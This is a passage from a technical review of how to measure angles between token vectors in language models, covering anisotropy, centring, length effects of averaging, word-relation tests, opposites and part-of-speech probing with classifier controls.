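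*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* also measures the shared part directly, by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. If all the vectors are equally long, the square of this ratio is very nearly the mean cosine. The length of the average vector is misleading without the division. Shravan found an average vector of length 22 in GPT-OSS-120B, ten times the next longest, and called the model far more anisotropic than the others. But GPT-OSS-120B's mean cosine of 0.05 is lower than Llama-3.2-1B's. The two figures are consistent if GPT-OSS-120B's embedding vectors are about 100 long.

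### Where the unevenness comes from

The best-supported explanation for the shared vector in embedding tables is the training algorithm. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) start with the fact that, after each prediction, training moves the correct token's unembedding vector towards the model's final vector, *h*, and moves every other token's vector away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.3 and 0.1. The moves are +0.4*h*, −0.3*h* and −0.1*h*, which add up to zero, so the average vector does not change.

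Adam, the most widely used training algorithm for language models, adjusts the step size for each token, taking larger steps for rare ones. If the third token is rare and its step doubles, the moves add up to −0.1*h*, and the average drifts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether all tokens shared one step size. In the smallest model, after 5 billion tokens of text, the ratio of the average vector's length to the typical length was 0.67 with standard Adam and 0.01 with a shared step size. With 20 billion tokens, the ratio for standard Adam rose to 0.82. The cosines also agreed much better with human ratings of word similarity when tokens shared a step size.

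The drift begins with the unembedding vectors, which tied models also use as embedding vectors, so it may explain why those models have high baselines. It has little effect on the model's predictions, because adding one vector to every unembedding vector shifts all the next-token scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) lists exceptions, including tied embeddings and rounding errors. It also describes a separate effect of Adam on rare tokens, which does change predictions and can't be removed by centring.

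A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect. Suppose one entry of a 768-entry vector is 30 for every token, and the other 767 are about 1 in size with random signs. The large entry adds 900 to every dot product and the squared length is about 1,667, so unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 0.54. Centring removes the large entry here because it is the same for every token. If it were 30 for some tokens and −30 for others, centring would not remove it, and the cosine would mostly show whether two tokens have the same sign in that entry.

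Word frequency also affects the vectors. Rare tokens are seldom the correct answer, so training mostly pushes all their unembedding vectors away from whatever the model's final vectors have in common. This alone can give two rare words similar vectors. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed embedding vectors through training and measured how far each one strayed from its own average position. In two families of decoders, the vectors of frequent tokens tended to stray less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between this distance and the logarithm of word frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, an encoder trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the correlation was −0.2 and 0.1. Random pairs used as a baseline should therefore match the words of interest in frequency.

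None of this explains why residual vectors can be so much closer together than embedding vectors. Godey and colleagues (2024), cited by Bernas and colleagues, propose that attention itself produces anisotropy whatever the training objective. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues found that letting each token in a small Llama model attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones raised the cosines between random words at every layer, the opposite of what they had expected.

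Bernas and colleagues propose that training strengthens a few directions early on and that the imbalance persists. In ten models, they identified the directions in which residual vectors varied most during the first 30% of training. The training signal in these directions was often at least ten times as strong as in an equal number of other directions, and the difference was usually smaller late in training. Part of this result comes from the measure itself, a product that includes the residual vectors and so tends to be large wherever those vectors vary most. The experiment is compatible with their account but does not rule out the others.

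Anisotropy complicates the measurement of angles, but it is not necessarily a fault in the model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had some of the highest baselines in the study by Holmström and colleagues, and they were also the best at applying what they learned in English to other languages.

### Correcting for the baseline

Centring, which subtracts the average vector from every vector, is the simplest correction and usually the first to try. It assumes that the average contains nothing of interest, and whether that is true depends on the words averaged. Centring on nouns alone removes whatever all nouns share, which would spoil a comparison of nouns with verbs. Centring a small set also gives unrelated words negative cosines. If n vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, centring gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three words and −0.11 for ten. The effect is negligible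 with a thousand words.

Centred vectors can have a mean cosine of zero and still be unevenly spread. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had a mean cosine of 0.99 before centring, but 98% of the variation around the average took 3,477 directions to capture in OPT and only two in Qwen3. If most tokens in Qwen3 vary this way, their centred cosines can fall almost anywhere between −1 and 1, and a cosine of 0.6 is not evidence that two words are related. A few extreme vectors, such as those of first tokens, could also explain why two directions were enough. Plotting the random pairs again after centring would show which explanation is right.

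Removing the top components deals with this by deleting both the average and the directions of greatest variation. Mu and Viswanath introduced the method in 2018 for older word vectors, where those directions mostly reflected word frequency. In transformers, however, Bernas and colleagues point to evidence that some of the prominent directions encode grammar, so deleting them could remove the information needed to study parts of speech.

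Holmström and colleagues tested what these directions contain by training linear classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a token came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the top two directions did no better than guessing, while one given only the rest was right at least 96% of the time. Deleting the top directions would therefore not harm a study of languages in that model. But in OPT and XGLM the top directions held most of the information about language, so deleting them is safe only if researchers check what they contained.

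Rescaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation stops a few large ones from dominating the angle, but it also gives a coordinate that barely varies, perhaps only through noise, as much weight as any other. The rescaled angle may also have little to do with what the model computes, because later layers receive the coordinates at their original sizes, apart from normalisation.

Another kind of rescaling adjusts the cosine instead of the vectors. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts the baseline for the model and layer from the cosine, then divides by one minus the baseline. In the example with the shared vector, this gives (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, the same as centring. This makes models with different baselines easier to compare, but it does not change how pairs rank, so it cannot correct a wrong nearest neighbour. It also magnifies errors.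 With a baseline of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the cosine becomes 0.1 in the result.

A researcher can avoid the question of scale by reporting ranks instead of cosines, for example that *toast* is the third-nearest word to *bread*, or that the pair is closer than 99.9% of random pairs. After centring, Holmström and colleagues recalculated a measure based on each token's five nearest neighbours, and it changed by an average of only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But ranks don't show how much closer one word is than another. Even a word with no relatives in the vocabulary has a nearest neighbour, and hubs appear near the top of many words' lists of neighbours.

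### Averages and the length of a text

Averaging over tokens raises the cosine between texts even when they have nothing in common. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain this with the same picture of a shared vector plus individual parts. The shared vector survives averaging intact, while the individual parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If r is the squared length of a typical individual part divided by the squared length of the shared vector, the expected cosine between the averages of m and n tokens is about

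1 / (√(1 + r/m) × √(1 + r/n))

In the example above, r is 1. Two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, two averages of 10 tokens have a cosine of 0.91, and two averages of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99. The angle falls from 60 degrees to 8 degrees even though all the tokens are unrelated. Mitra and Kumar confirmed the effect with random vectors and no model.

They then looked at 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python and three other languages. Earlier work had found that code models represent other languages as close to Python. Across four models, the ratio between the lengths of the shortest and longest solutions accounted for 52% to 75% of the variation in this closeness. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

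Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks close to the other languages because its solutions use fewer tokens. Their formula implies the opposite, since averaging over fewer tokens should lower its cosine with everything else. Length clearly affects these measurements, but it does not explain Python's closeness to the other languages. A second measure, which compares tokens at matching positions without averaging them, removed nearly all the influence of length in Mistral-7B.

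The same effect applies to a word's average over many sentences. Suppose each occurrence of a word is the sum of a shared vector, a vector for the word and a vector for the context, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Single occurrences of two unrelated words then have a cosine of 1/3. Averaging each word over 50 sentences nearly eliminates the context part and raises the cosine to 0.495. Every pair of averaged words would look related against a baseline from single occurrences, so the random pairs in the baseline need the same number of sentences per word as the pairs of interest.

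## Measuring the angle between words of related meaning

Suppose *hot* and *cold* have a centred cosine of 0.5 in a model where random pairs almost never exceed 0.3. The two words are evidently related in the model, but synonyms, two animals, or a noun and its plural could have the same cosine. To learn which relations produce small angles, a researcher needs a separate list of pairs for each relation and a control for every pair.

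### Five relations behind one cosine

| Relation | Example | What the words share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | big, large | meaning, grammar and most contexts |
| Opposites | hot, cold | topic, grammar and most contexts |
| Members of one category | cat, dog | a general kind and many contexts |
| Words that occur together | bread, butter | a topic, and often the same sentence |
| Forms of one word | cat, cats | meaning, but not all of their grammar |

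*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large graph of Turkish synonyms, notes that opposites and members of one category can look as similar as true synonyms. Some pairs belong to two rows of the table. *Bread* and *butter* occur together, but both are foods, so either fact could explain a small angle between them. *Car* and *road* are a cleaner example of words that occur together, and *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) contrasts them with the synonyms *car* and *automobile*. Forms of one word need their own list because spelling and inflection variants have the highest cosines in many embedding tables and would inflate the average for synonyms.

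There are also different kinds of opposites. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to score word pairs separately for similarity and relatedness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompt sets relatedness at 0.30 to 0.45 for contrasts such as *hot* and *cold*, 0.40 to 0.55 for reversed actions such as *cork* and *uncork*, and 0.65 to 0.80 for paired roles such as *buyer* and *seller*. These ranges are scoring instructions rather than measurements, but they show why a list that mixes the three kinds could give a misleading average.

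Cosine is also symmetric. Diera and Scherp (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* that it is the same for *dog* and *animal* as for *animal* and *dog*, so it can't show which word is more general.

### From a list of pairs to a verdict

Diera and Scherp took 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and added 1,000 random pairs checked for any relation. Random pairs are enough for a baseline, but they may differ from the related pairs in more than meaning. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found that words of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout the training of Pythia-12B. *Big* and *large* may therefore be closer than a random pair just because both are common.

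Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, made controls by shuffling the words of the synonym list into new pairs, and did the same for the opposites. The control pairs contain the same words as the original pairs, so the words' frequency, length and spelling can't explain a difference in the averages. The shuffling should stay within one part of speech, or the controls will pair nouns with verbs. Even then, the two words in a control pair may be less close in frequency than the two synonyms were.

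A stricter method is to keep the first word of each pair and replace the second with an unrelated word of the same part of speech and similar frequency and length. The test then runs as follows:

1. Fix the list of pairs and controls before looking at any vectors.
2. Subtract the average vector of a broad vocabulary and calculate every cosine.
3. Find the difference between the mean cosine of the related pairs and that of the controls.
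4. Find the chance that a randomly chosen related pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen control. A chance of 0.5 means that the relation makes no difference.
5. Run a permutation test, which swaps the labels "related" and "control" within rows in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

The cosines in this table are invented to show the calculation.

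| Word | Synonym | Centred cosine | Control | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | large | 0.48 | early | 0.11 |
| quick | fast | 0.41 | poor | 0.02 |
| tiny | small | 0.37 | white | 0.13 |
| angry | mad | 0.33 | wet | 0.08 |
| odd | strange | 0.32 | ancient | 0.05 |
| rich | wealthy | 0.19 | organic | 0.21 |
| **Mean** | | **0.35** | | **0.10** |

The mean cosine is 0.25 higher for the synonym pairs than for the controls. When each of the six synonym pairs is compared with each of the six controls, the synonyms have the higher cosine in 35 of the 36 comparisons, or 97%. The only exception is *rich* and *wealthy* against *rich* and *organic*. The permutation test swaps the synonym and control labels within rows, which can be done in 2⁶ = 64 ways for six rows. Only the real labels and the labels with the *rich* row swapped give a difference of 0.25 or more. If the labels were meaningless,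 a difference this large would occur 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time.

In this invented model, synonyms are closer together than matched controls, but the evidence is fairly thin. With only six rows, the permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1 in 64, while ten rows would allow 1 in 1,024. If the same word appears in many rows, the rows are not independent and the test overstates the evidence.

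Opposites and members of the same category might well show the same average difference of 0.25, so the researcher would have to test them before concluding that the positions of the word vectors depend on synonymy. Individual pairs can also differ from the average. The angle between *rich* and *wealthy* was no smaller than the angle for their control.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers can ask people how similar the two words in each pair are, instead of sorting the pairs into related and unrelated. They then check whether the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the people's ratings. They usually measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

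SimLex-999 has ratings for 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) has a much larger set of verb pairs. According to *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022), SimVerb-3500 covers 827 verbs and gives each pair a score from 0 to 10 and a label for its relation, such as synonym or antonym. Researchers can use these labels to check whether vectors that score well overall still fail on antonyms.

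Both sets rate similarity, so *car* and *road* should score low. Older sets such as WordSim-353 and MEN also give high scores to related words. *SimLex-999* (2014), the paper that introduced the first set, reports that the models of the time captured association better than similarity, and that most of their difficulty came from pairs that were strongly associated but not similar. A model could therefore score well on WordSim-353 without being able to distinguish a similar pair, such as *car* and *automobile*, from a pair that is only related, such as *car* and *road*.

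The amount of text counted as a word's context affects which kind of rating its vector matches. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained context-free word vectors on Wikipedia, using either one or five neighbouring words on each side as context. The table gives their correlations for vectors with 100 entries.

| Ratings | One word each side | Five words each side |
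|---|---|---|
| Similarity: SimVerb-3500 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Similarity: SimLex-999 verbs | 0.221 | 0.140 |
| Similarity: SimLex-999 nouns | 0.427 | 0.393 |
| Similarity: SimLex-999 adjectives | 0.455 | 0.391 |
| Mixed: WordSim-353 nouns | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| Relatedness: MEN nouns | 0.724 | 0.744 |

Immediate neighbours limit which words can fill a position, so a narrow context window favours words that can replace each other. A wider window also captures the topic. Verbs score worst, partly because a single vector represents both the verb *run* and the noun *run*. Giving each word a separate vector for each part of speech raised the SimVerb-3500 score from 0.270 to 0.303.

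The embedding vectors of a decoder resemble the narrow-window vectors in this respect. Papadimitriou and Prince compared Pythia-12B's embedding vectors with two parts of WordSim-353 and found correlations of 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness. For GloVe, an older set of context-free vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. A small angle in Pythia's embedding table is therefore better evidence that two words are alike than that they share a topic. But Pythia's vectors matched the similarity ratings no better than GloVe's did, even though the model has 12 billion parameters. Its embedding table may have so little information about topics because the model can compute them in its layers.

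*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took vectors from inside a large language model whose prompt contained 48 examples. The cosines between these vectors had a correlation of 0.705 with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999, compared with 0.581 for BERT, the best of the study's baselines. On MTurk-771, a set of relatedness ratings, the model's correlation was 0.668, lower than FastText's 0.753.

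Replacing the cosine with a rank correlation between the entries of the two vectors raised the scores to 0.771 and 0.755. Ranks limit the influence of very large entries, so a few such entries may have distorted the cosines. But Papadimitriou and Prince, who worked with embedding vectors, got nearly identical results from ranks, cosines and straight-line distances.

They also tracked the embedding table during training. Its agreement with SimLex-999 was close to its final level after 10,000 of about 142,000 steps. The pairs that drew together most after step 20,000 were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *qubit* and *qubits*. A test on forms of one word could therefore give different results for two checkpoints of the same model, even if both scored the same on synonyms.

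### Groups of words in RoBERTa's embedding table

Pair lists cover only the relations a researcher thought of in advance. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, instead grouped all 50,265 embedding vectors of RoBERTa-base and then looked for what each group had in common. They used k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, here 200, and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until the groups barely change. K-means uses straight-line distance, so the groups depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their angles.

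Grindrod and Grindrod set aside 74 clusters made up of symbols, word parts or only a few tokens. They list 67 others as clear examples of shared meaning, including clothing, body parts, family members, time zones and sports teams. One cluster groups *smell*, *scent* and *aroma*. Another groups *medication*, *pharmaceutical* and *bacteria*, whose meanings share a topic but not a category. Spelling also affects which cluster a word is in. The table has separate entries for *John* with and without a space before it, which are in different clusters of names.

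The researchers chose the cluster labels after seeing the words, and some labels fit loosely. The five most central words in a cluster labelled "Commerce" are *transformation*, *implementation*, *reduction*, *evaluation* and *inception*, which have more in common as abstract nouns ending in *-ion* than as words about commerce.

A second experiment relied less on judgement. Grindrod and Grindrod used published ratings of words on five scales to test whether the ratings in each cluster differed from those in a random set of the same number of words. They drew 100,000 random sets for each cluster and counted the cluster as sensitive only if its ratings were less probable than those of practically all the random sets. In the cluster around *horrible* and *disgusting*, 79% of the 340 rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words.

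| Scale | Sensitive clusters out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness (how perceptible the thing is) | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Valence (pleasantness) | 27 |
| Iconicity (whether the word's form resembles its meaning) | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

Chance can't explain these counts, because at a threshold of 5 in 100,000, the thousand tests would produce a false positive in only about one of every twenty repetitions of the study. The authors discount two of the taboo clusters, which had one rated word each, and one of the age clusters. They also doubt the result for iconicity because no sensitive cluster clearly captures it.

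Grindrod and Grindrod acknowledge that a cluster may follow a scale only because it follows something related to that scale. Their argument that grammar and word form alone could not produce these patterns is less convincing for concreteness, because a cluster of adverbs would be less concrete than a random set of words whatever the adverbs meant. Age of learning is similarly tied to word frequency. Valence is the strongest evidence that the clusters reflect meaning, because *horrible* and *fantastic* are both adjectives but belong to different clusters.

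### Opposites

*Hot* and *cold* are opposites, but they share many contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example *the water is*, which either word can complete. Luisto compared synonyms and opposites in several sets of vectors, including BERT's embedding table and two text-embedding models from OpenAI. Synonyms and opposites had similar distributions of cosines, as did their shuffled controls, so no cutoff on the cosine would separate synonyms such as *big* and *large* from opposites such as *hot* and *cold*.

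The vectors of two opposites can be close together and still easy to tell apart. Suppose *hot* is the sum of a temperature vector of length 2 and a perpendicular vector *p* of length 1, and *cold* is the same temperature vector minus *p*. Their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has a squared length of 5, so their cosine is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Two synonyms that share both the temperature vector and *p*, but also have features of their own, can have the same cosine. Subtracting *cold* from *hot* leaves 2*p*, which contains only the contrast between them.

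In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) looked for such a contrast inside clusters. Korun divided the embedding table of each of 11 models, mostly encoders, into 40 clusters and used a list of 231 pairs of opposites. For each cluster that contained both words of at least two pairs, Korun subtracted one word of each pair from the other and took the main direction of these differences as the polarity axis. Korun then calculated α, the range of the cluster along this axis divided by the average distance of its members from the centre. The average α was between 0.87 and 1.11 in every model, well above Korun's threshold of 0.5.

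That threshold is a weak test. BERT-base has about 540 tokens per cluster. If they varied evenly along 100 directions, the standard deviation along each would be a tenth of the radius. Since 540 values typically span about six standard deviations, even an arbitrary direction would have an α of about 0.6. Comparing against axes made from shuffled pairs in the same cluster would be a better test. As Korun notes, the averages also come from only 3 to 11 clusters per model.

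Korun also found that opposites in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, while those in different clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50, and took this to confirm that opposites share a topic. But clustering groups nearby vectors, so any kind of word pair would tend to have higher cosines within a cluster than across clusters. Random pairs in BERT-base average about 0.42, so opposites in different clusters may be hardly closer there than unrelated words.

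*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) gives better evidence that contrasts have directions, because it tests the directions on words and ratings not used to build them. For a scale such as kind–cruel, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scaled the differences to equal length and averaged them. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the vector of each of 301 other words. For 28 scales in the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models, the correlations of these cosines with people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

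Kozlowski and colleagues changed the models' answers by moving words' embedding vectors. Moving *winter* towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model associate it more with "kind". These side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two directions. People's ratings on such scales are also correlated, so the overlap may be part of the words' meaning. In line with this, correcting for anisotropy with a rescaling that evened out the spread of the vectors lowered the average match with human ratings by about 20%, so such a correction can remove information about meaning.

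No single direction separates all opposites from all synonyms, because *hot* and *cold* differ in temperature while *kind* and *cruel* differ in something else. Luisto trained classifiers to tell pairs of opposites from pairs of synonyms using the difference between the two words' vectors. With BERT's embedding vectors and no word shared between training and test pairs, a linear classifier was right 47% of the time and a small neural network 70%. The linear classifier's result is unsurprising, because reversing a pair flips the sign of the difference but leaves the label unchanged, and a linear rule can't account for that. When words could appear in both training and test pairs, the network's accuracy rose to 84%, so some of that accuracy came from memorizing individual words.

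Diera and Scherp report a much higher figure for Llama 3.1 8B. They put both words in a short sentence, averaged the residual vectors of all its tokens and trained a linear classifier to choose among four relations and "random". At its best layer, the classifier correctly classified 98% of opposites and 74% of synonyms. In the model's middle layers, raw cosines were nearly identical for all the relations, and Diera and Scherp conclude that similarity measures are misleading.

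However, the two results are not directly comparable. The classifier received vectors from a sentence containing both words, so the model's attention could already have combined them, while the cosines came from words without those sentences. A high baseline also produces raw cosines near 1, and centring the vectors might have revealed a difference. The classifier result shows that the model distinguishes opposites from synonyms when it reads them together, but not that the two words' separate vectors contain the distinction.

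Counter-fitting, an older remedy, changes the vectors by pushing known opposites apart and pulling known synonyms together. It requires lists of both, and the adjusted angles are no longer those of the original model.

### Why shared contexts produce small angles

*Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) explains the angles by how training changes each vector. Whenever *bread* follows *fresh* in the training text, the embedding vector of *fresh* moves towards the unembedding vector of *bread*, with a correction for what the model already predicted. Over many sentences, the embedding vector moves towards a mixture of unembedding vectors, each weighted by how often its token comes next. Tokens with similar next-token distributions therefore end up with similar embedding vectors. Unembedding vectors depend in the same way on the tokens that come before.

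Yao and Xu tested the idea on small models that learned to add, where they could control the statistics. Each problem contained a starting number and two tokens that each stood for adding an amount from 11 to 20. When different amounts led to different answers, the embedding vectors for 11 and 12 became more alike than those for 11 and 20. In another version, the answers wrapped around like hours on a clock, so every amount had the same overall distribution of answers and appeared with the same numbers. A linear model then gave all ten tokens nearly the same direction. A network with a nonlinear step could also use the combinations of inputs and answers, and its vectors were again ordered by amount. Tokens with different functions can become almost parallel when the statistics available to the model don't distinguish them.

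Yao and Xu also trained models with the Qwen2.5 design on real text, using parts of the Pile, a large public collection. The cosine between two tokens' embedding vectors followed the cosine between their next-token distributions, most closely for very similar pairs. For the released Qwen2.5-3B, which has tied embeddings, they reproduced the main groups of similar tokens and the order of the digits 0 to 9 by combining the distributions of next and previous tokens. They warn that the method may not work for every released model, because the result depends on the starting vectors and the exact training text. Their derivation leaves out attention.

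Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a more general link for unembedding vectors, in which a context can be the whole preceding text. The theorem uses a measure of how much the contexts of two tokens overlap. In an invented example, the contexts *the water is*, *she felt*, *the oven is* and *the freezer is* have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for *hot*, and 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.2 for *cold*. The overlap is the sum, over all contexts, of the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which here is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The Hellinger distance *h* is the square root of one minus the overlap, here about 0.45. It is 0 when every context has the same probability for both tokens and 1 when the tokens share no contexts.

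If *D* is the straight-line distance between the two tokens' vectors, the theorem states that

√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/p) ≤ h ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/p)

Here ε is the model's average prediction error, measured against the true next-token probabilities, and *p* is the frequency of the rarer token. The constants *b* and *B* limit how much the model's final vectors vary along the directions in which token vectors differ. When ε is small, tokens with the same contexts must have nearby vectors, and tokens with different contexts must have distant ones. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

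Since *h* can't exceed 1, the bounds are useless once ε/p reaches 1. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the prediction error ε must be below 0.0001, and keeping the error term to 0.1 requires an ε of one in a million. The lower bound is also useless if the final vectors barely vary in some direction, because *b* is then close to 0. The theorem explains why context and distance should go together, but it can't guarantee the angle between two particular words in a real model.

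It also concerns distances rather than angles. For two vectors of equal length *r*, the distance D and the angle θ are related by D² = 2r²(1 − cos θ), so each determines the other. Vectors of unequal length can be far apart and still point the same way. Adding the same vector to every token leaves all the distances unchanged but can alter every cosine, which is another reason to centre the vectors before measuring angles.

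A model's predictions don't determine the angles between its token vectors. For instance, Wang notes that doubling the first entry of every token vector and halving the first entry of every final vector leaves all the scores unchanged. The model behaves identically, but the angles between its token vectors change. The learned rescaling in normalisation can also change these angles. The arrangement a model ends up with depends on its starting vectors and its training algorithm.

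After training, the vectors of rare words still partly reflect their random starting values. Papadimitriou and Prince found that in Pythia-12B, only the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their random initial arrangement. Part of the angle between two rare words may therefore be left over from those starting values, so common synonyms are likely to give a clearer result than rare ones.

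## Testing whether parts of speech form clusters

The claim that nouns form a cluster can mean that two nouns are usually closer in angle than a noun and a verb, or that nouns make up a compact group with a gap around it. It can also mean only that a linear classifier, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can tell nouns from verbs. Much of the published evidence consists of classifier scores, but a classifier can label every vector correctly even when the vectors form no groups.

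### A perfect classifier without clusters

Suppose a model's centred vectors have only two entries, one for topic (food or transport) and one for grammar (noun or verb).

| Word | Topic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 3 | 1 |
| car | −3 | 1 |
| eat | 3 | −1 |
| drive | −3 | −1 |

The grammar entry is positive for both nouns and negative for both verbs, so a classifier that uses only this entry can separate nouns from verbs without error. Yet the cosine between *bread* and *car* is (−9 + 1) / 10 = −0.8, an angle of 143 degrees, while *bread* and *eat* have a cosine of 0.8 and an angle of 37 degrees. Topic accounts for nine-tenths of each vector's squared length, so the angles depend mostly on topic.

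The four-word example is an extreme case. If each vector in the table represented hundreds of words, half of the pairs within a class would share a topic, and the mean cosine would be 0.1 within classes and −0.1 between them. But if the topic entries were 30 and −30, these means would be 0.001 and −0.001, and the classifier would still label every word correctly.

### A measurement for each meaning

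To compare angles, a researcher subtracts one average from another:

gap = mean cosine of same-class pairs − mean cosine of different-class pairs

The four words have a gap of −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7, so words of the same class are further apart than words of different classes.

The usual measure of compactness is the silhouette score. For each word, *a* is the average distance to the other words of its class, and *b* is the average distance to the words of the nearest other class. The word's score is

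s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the scores are then averaged over all words. The result is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, about 0 for groups with hardly any separation, and negative for overlapping ones. The formula works with any distance. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) recommends cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, because a vector's length also depends on word frequency, position and normalisation. For *bread*, *a* is 1.8 and *b* is the average of 0.2 and 2, or 1.1, so the score is −0.39. The other three words have the same score.

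The manual's toolkit also scores each pair of groups separately, because an isolated third group can look artificially clean when all the groups are scored together. Punctuation marks could easily have this effect in a test of parts of speech.

The measure of separability is the classifier's accuracy on words it did not see in training. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

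Papadimitriou and Prince ran a version of the angle test on the embedding vectors of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They assigned each pair of words a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if not, then correlated these values with the distances between the vectors. The correlation was positive but lower than the correlations with similarity of meaning. Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect a high value, since a yes-or-no label captures only one simple relation between two words. The fit improved when they combined part of speech with finer dictionary tags, such as *transitive* and *informal*.

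They also point out that their method can't separate grammar from word frequency. Function words such as *the* and *of* are far more common than most nouns, so comparing the two groups partly tests frequency. Comparing nouns with verbs of matched frequency is fairer.

There is weaker evidence that parts of speech form compact groups. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's embedding vectors into 200 clusters and found a few that contained only adjectives, only verbs or only adverbs. They cite two adverb clusters and use the same two as examples of clusters of words ending in *-ly*, so spelling may explain these clusters as well as grammar does. Nouns were spread over many clusters, such as those for clothing and body parts.

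Vectors taken in context did not form neat groups by part of speech either. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (2020) reports that clustering them directly recovered parts of speech poorly. The results improved after the researchers trained a transformation that mapped the vectors into a smaller space designed for clustering. The original vectors contained information about parts of speech, but it did not determine which vectors were close together.

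### Classifiers that memorise words

A classifier can score well without finding any grammatical category. *The* is nearly always a determiner, so a classifier can label it correctly by memorising the label for its vector. The same is true of any word that appears in both the training and test sentences and usually has the same part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a classifier can tag words by memorization alone. They assigned each word a random tag from the usual set of 45 and used it wherever the word appeared, so *bread* might always be a preposition and *toast* always a pronoun. No grammatical pattern connects these tags, so a classifier can learn them only word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. Their vectors came from ELMo, which is not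 a transformer.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are similarly accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have got nearly all of its score by memorising. Even the linear classifier learned random tags for most of the text. Limiting it to ten directions lowered its accuracy on random tags to 64.0% but hardly changed its accuracy on real tags (97.0%).

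Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity, because *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control. This makes the control a different kind of task, one best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. That accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the classifier, and low selectivity may mean only that the vectors make words easy to identify.

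Newer models pass the test for a closely related property, inflection. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on 25 models to recognise inflections such as plural or past tense. For English, linear classifiers were right about 90% to 100% of the time, and across languages selectivity was between 40 and 60 percentage points. Classifiers trained to recognise a word's base form, such as *walk* for *walked*, also did well in early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero, a difference that would have been missed without the control.

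Li and Subramani also changed the vectors to see whether the classifier's labels would change. For example, they subtracted the average vector for *-ed* forms from the average vector for *-ing* forms. Adding the result to the vector for *jumped* could make the classifier label it as an *-ing* form. This shows that the classifier responds to that direction, but not whether the model does, because they checked the classifier's labels and not the model's predictions.

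A study of parts of speech can combine several controls:

- **Held-out words.** The classifier trains on some nouns and verbs and is tested on others. It can't have memorised the test words, but it may still rely on endings such as *-ing*.
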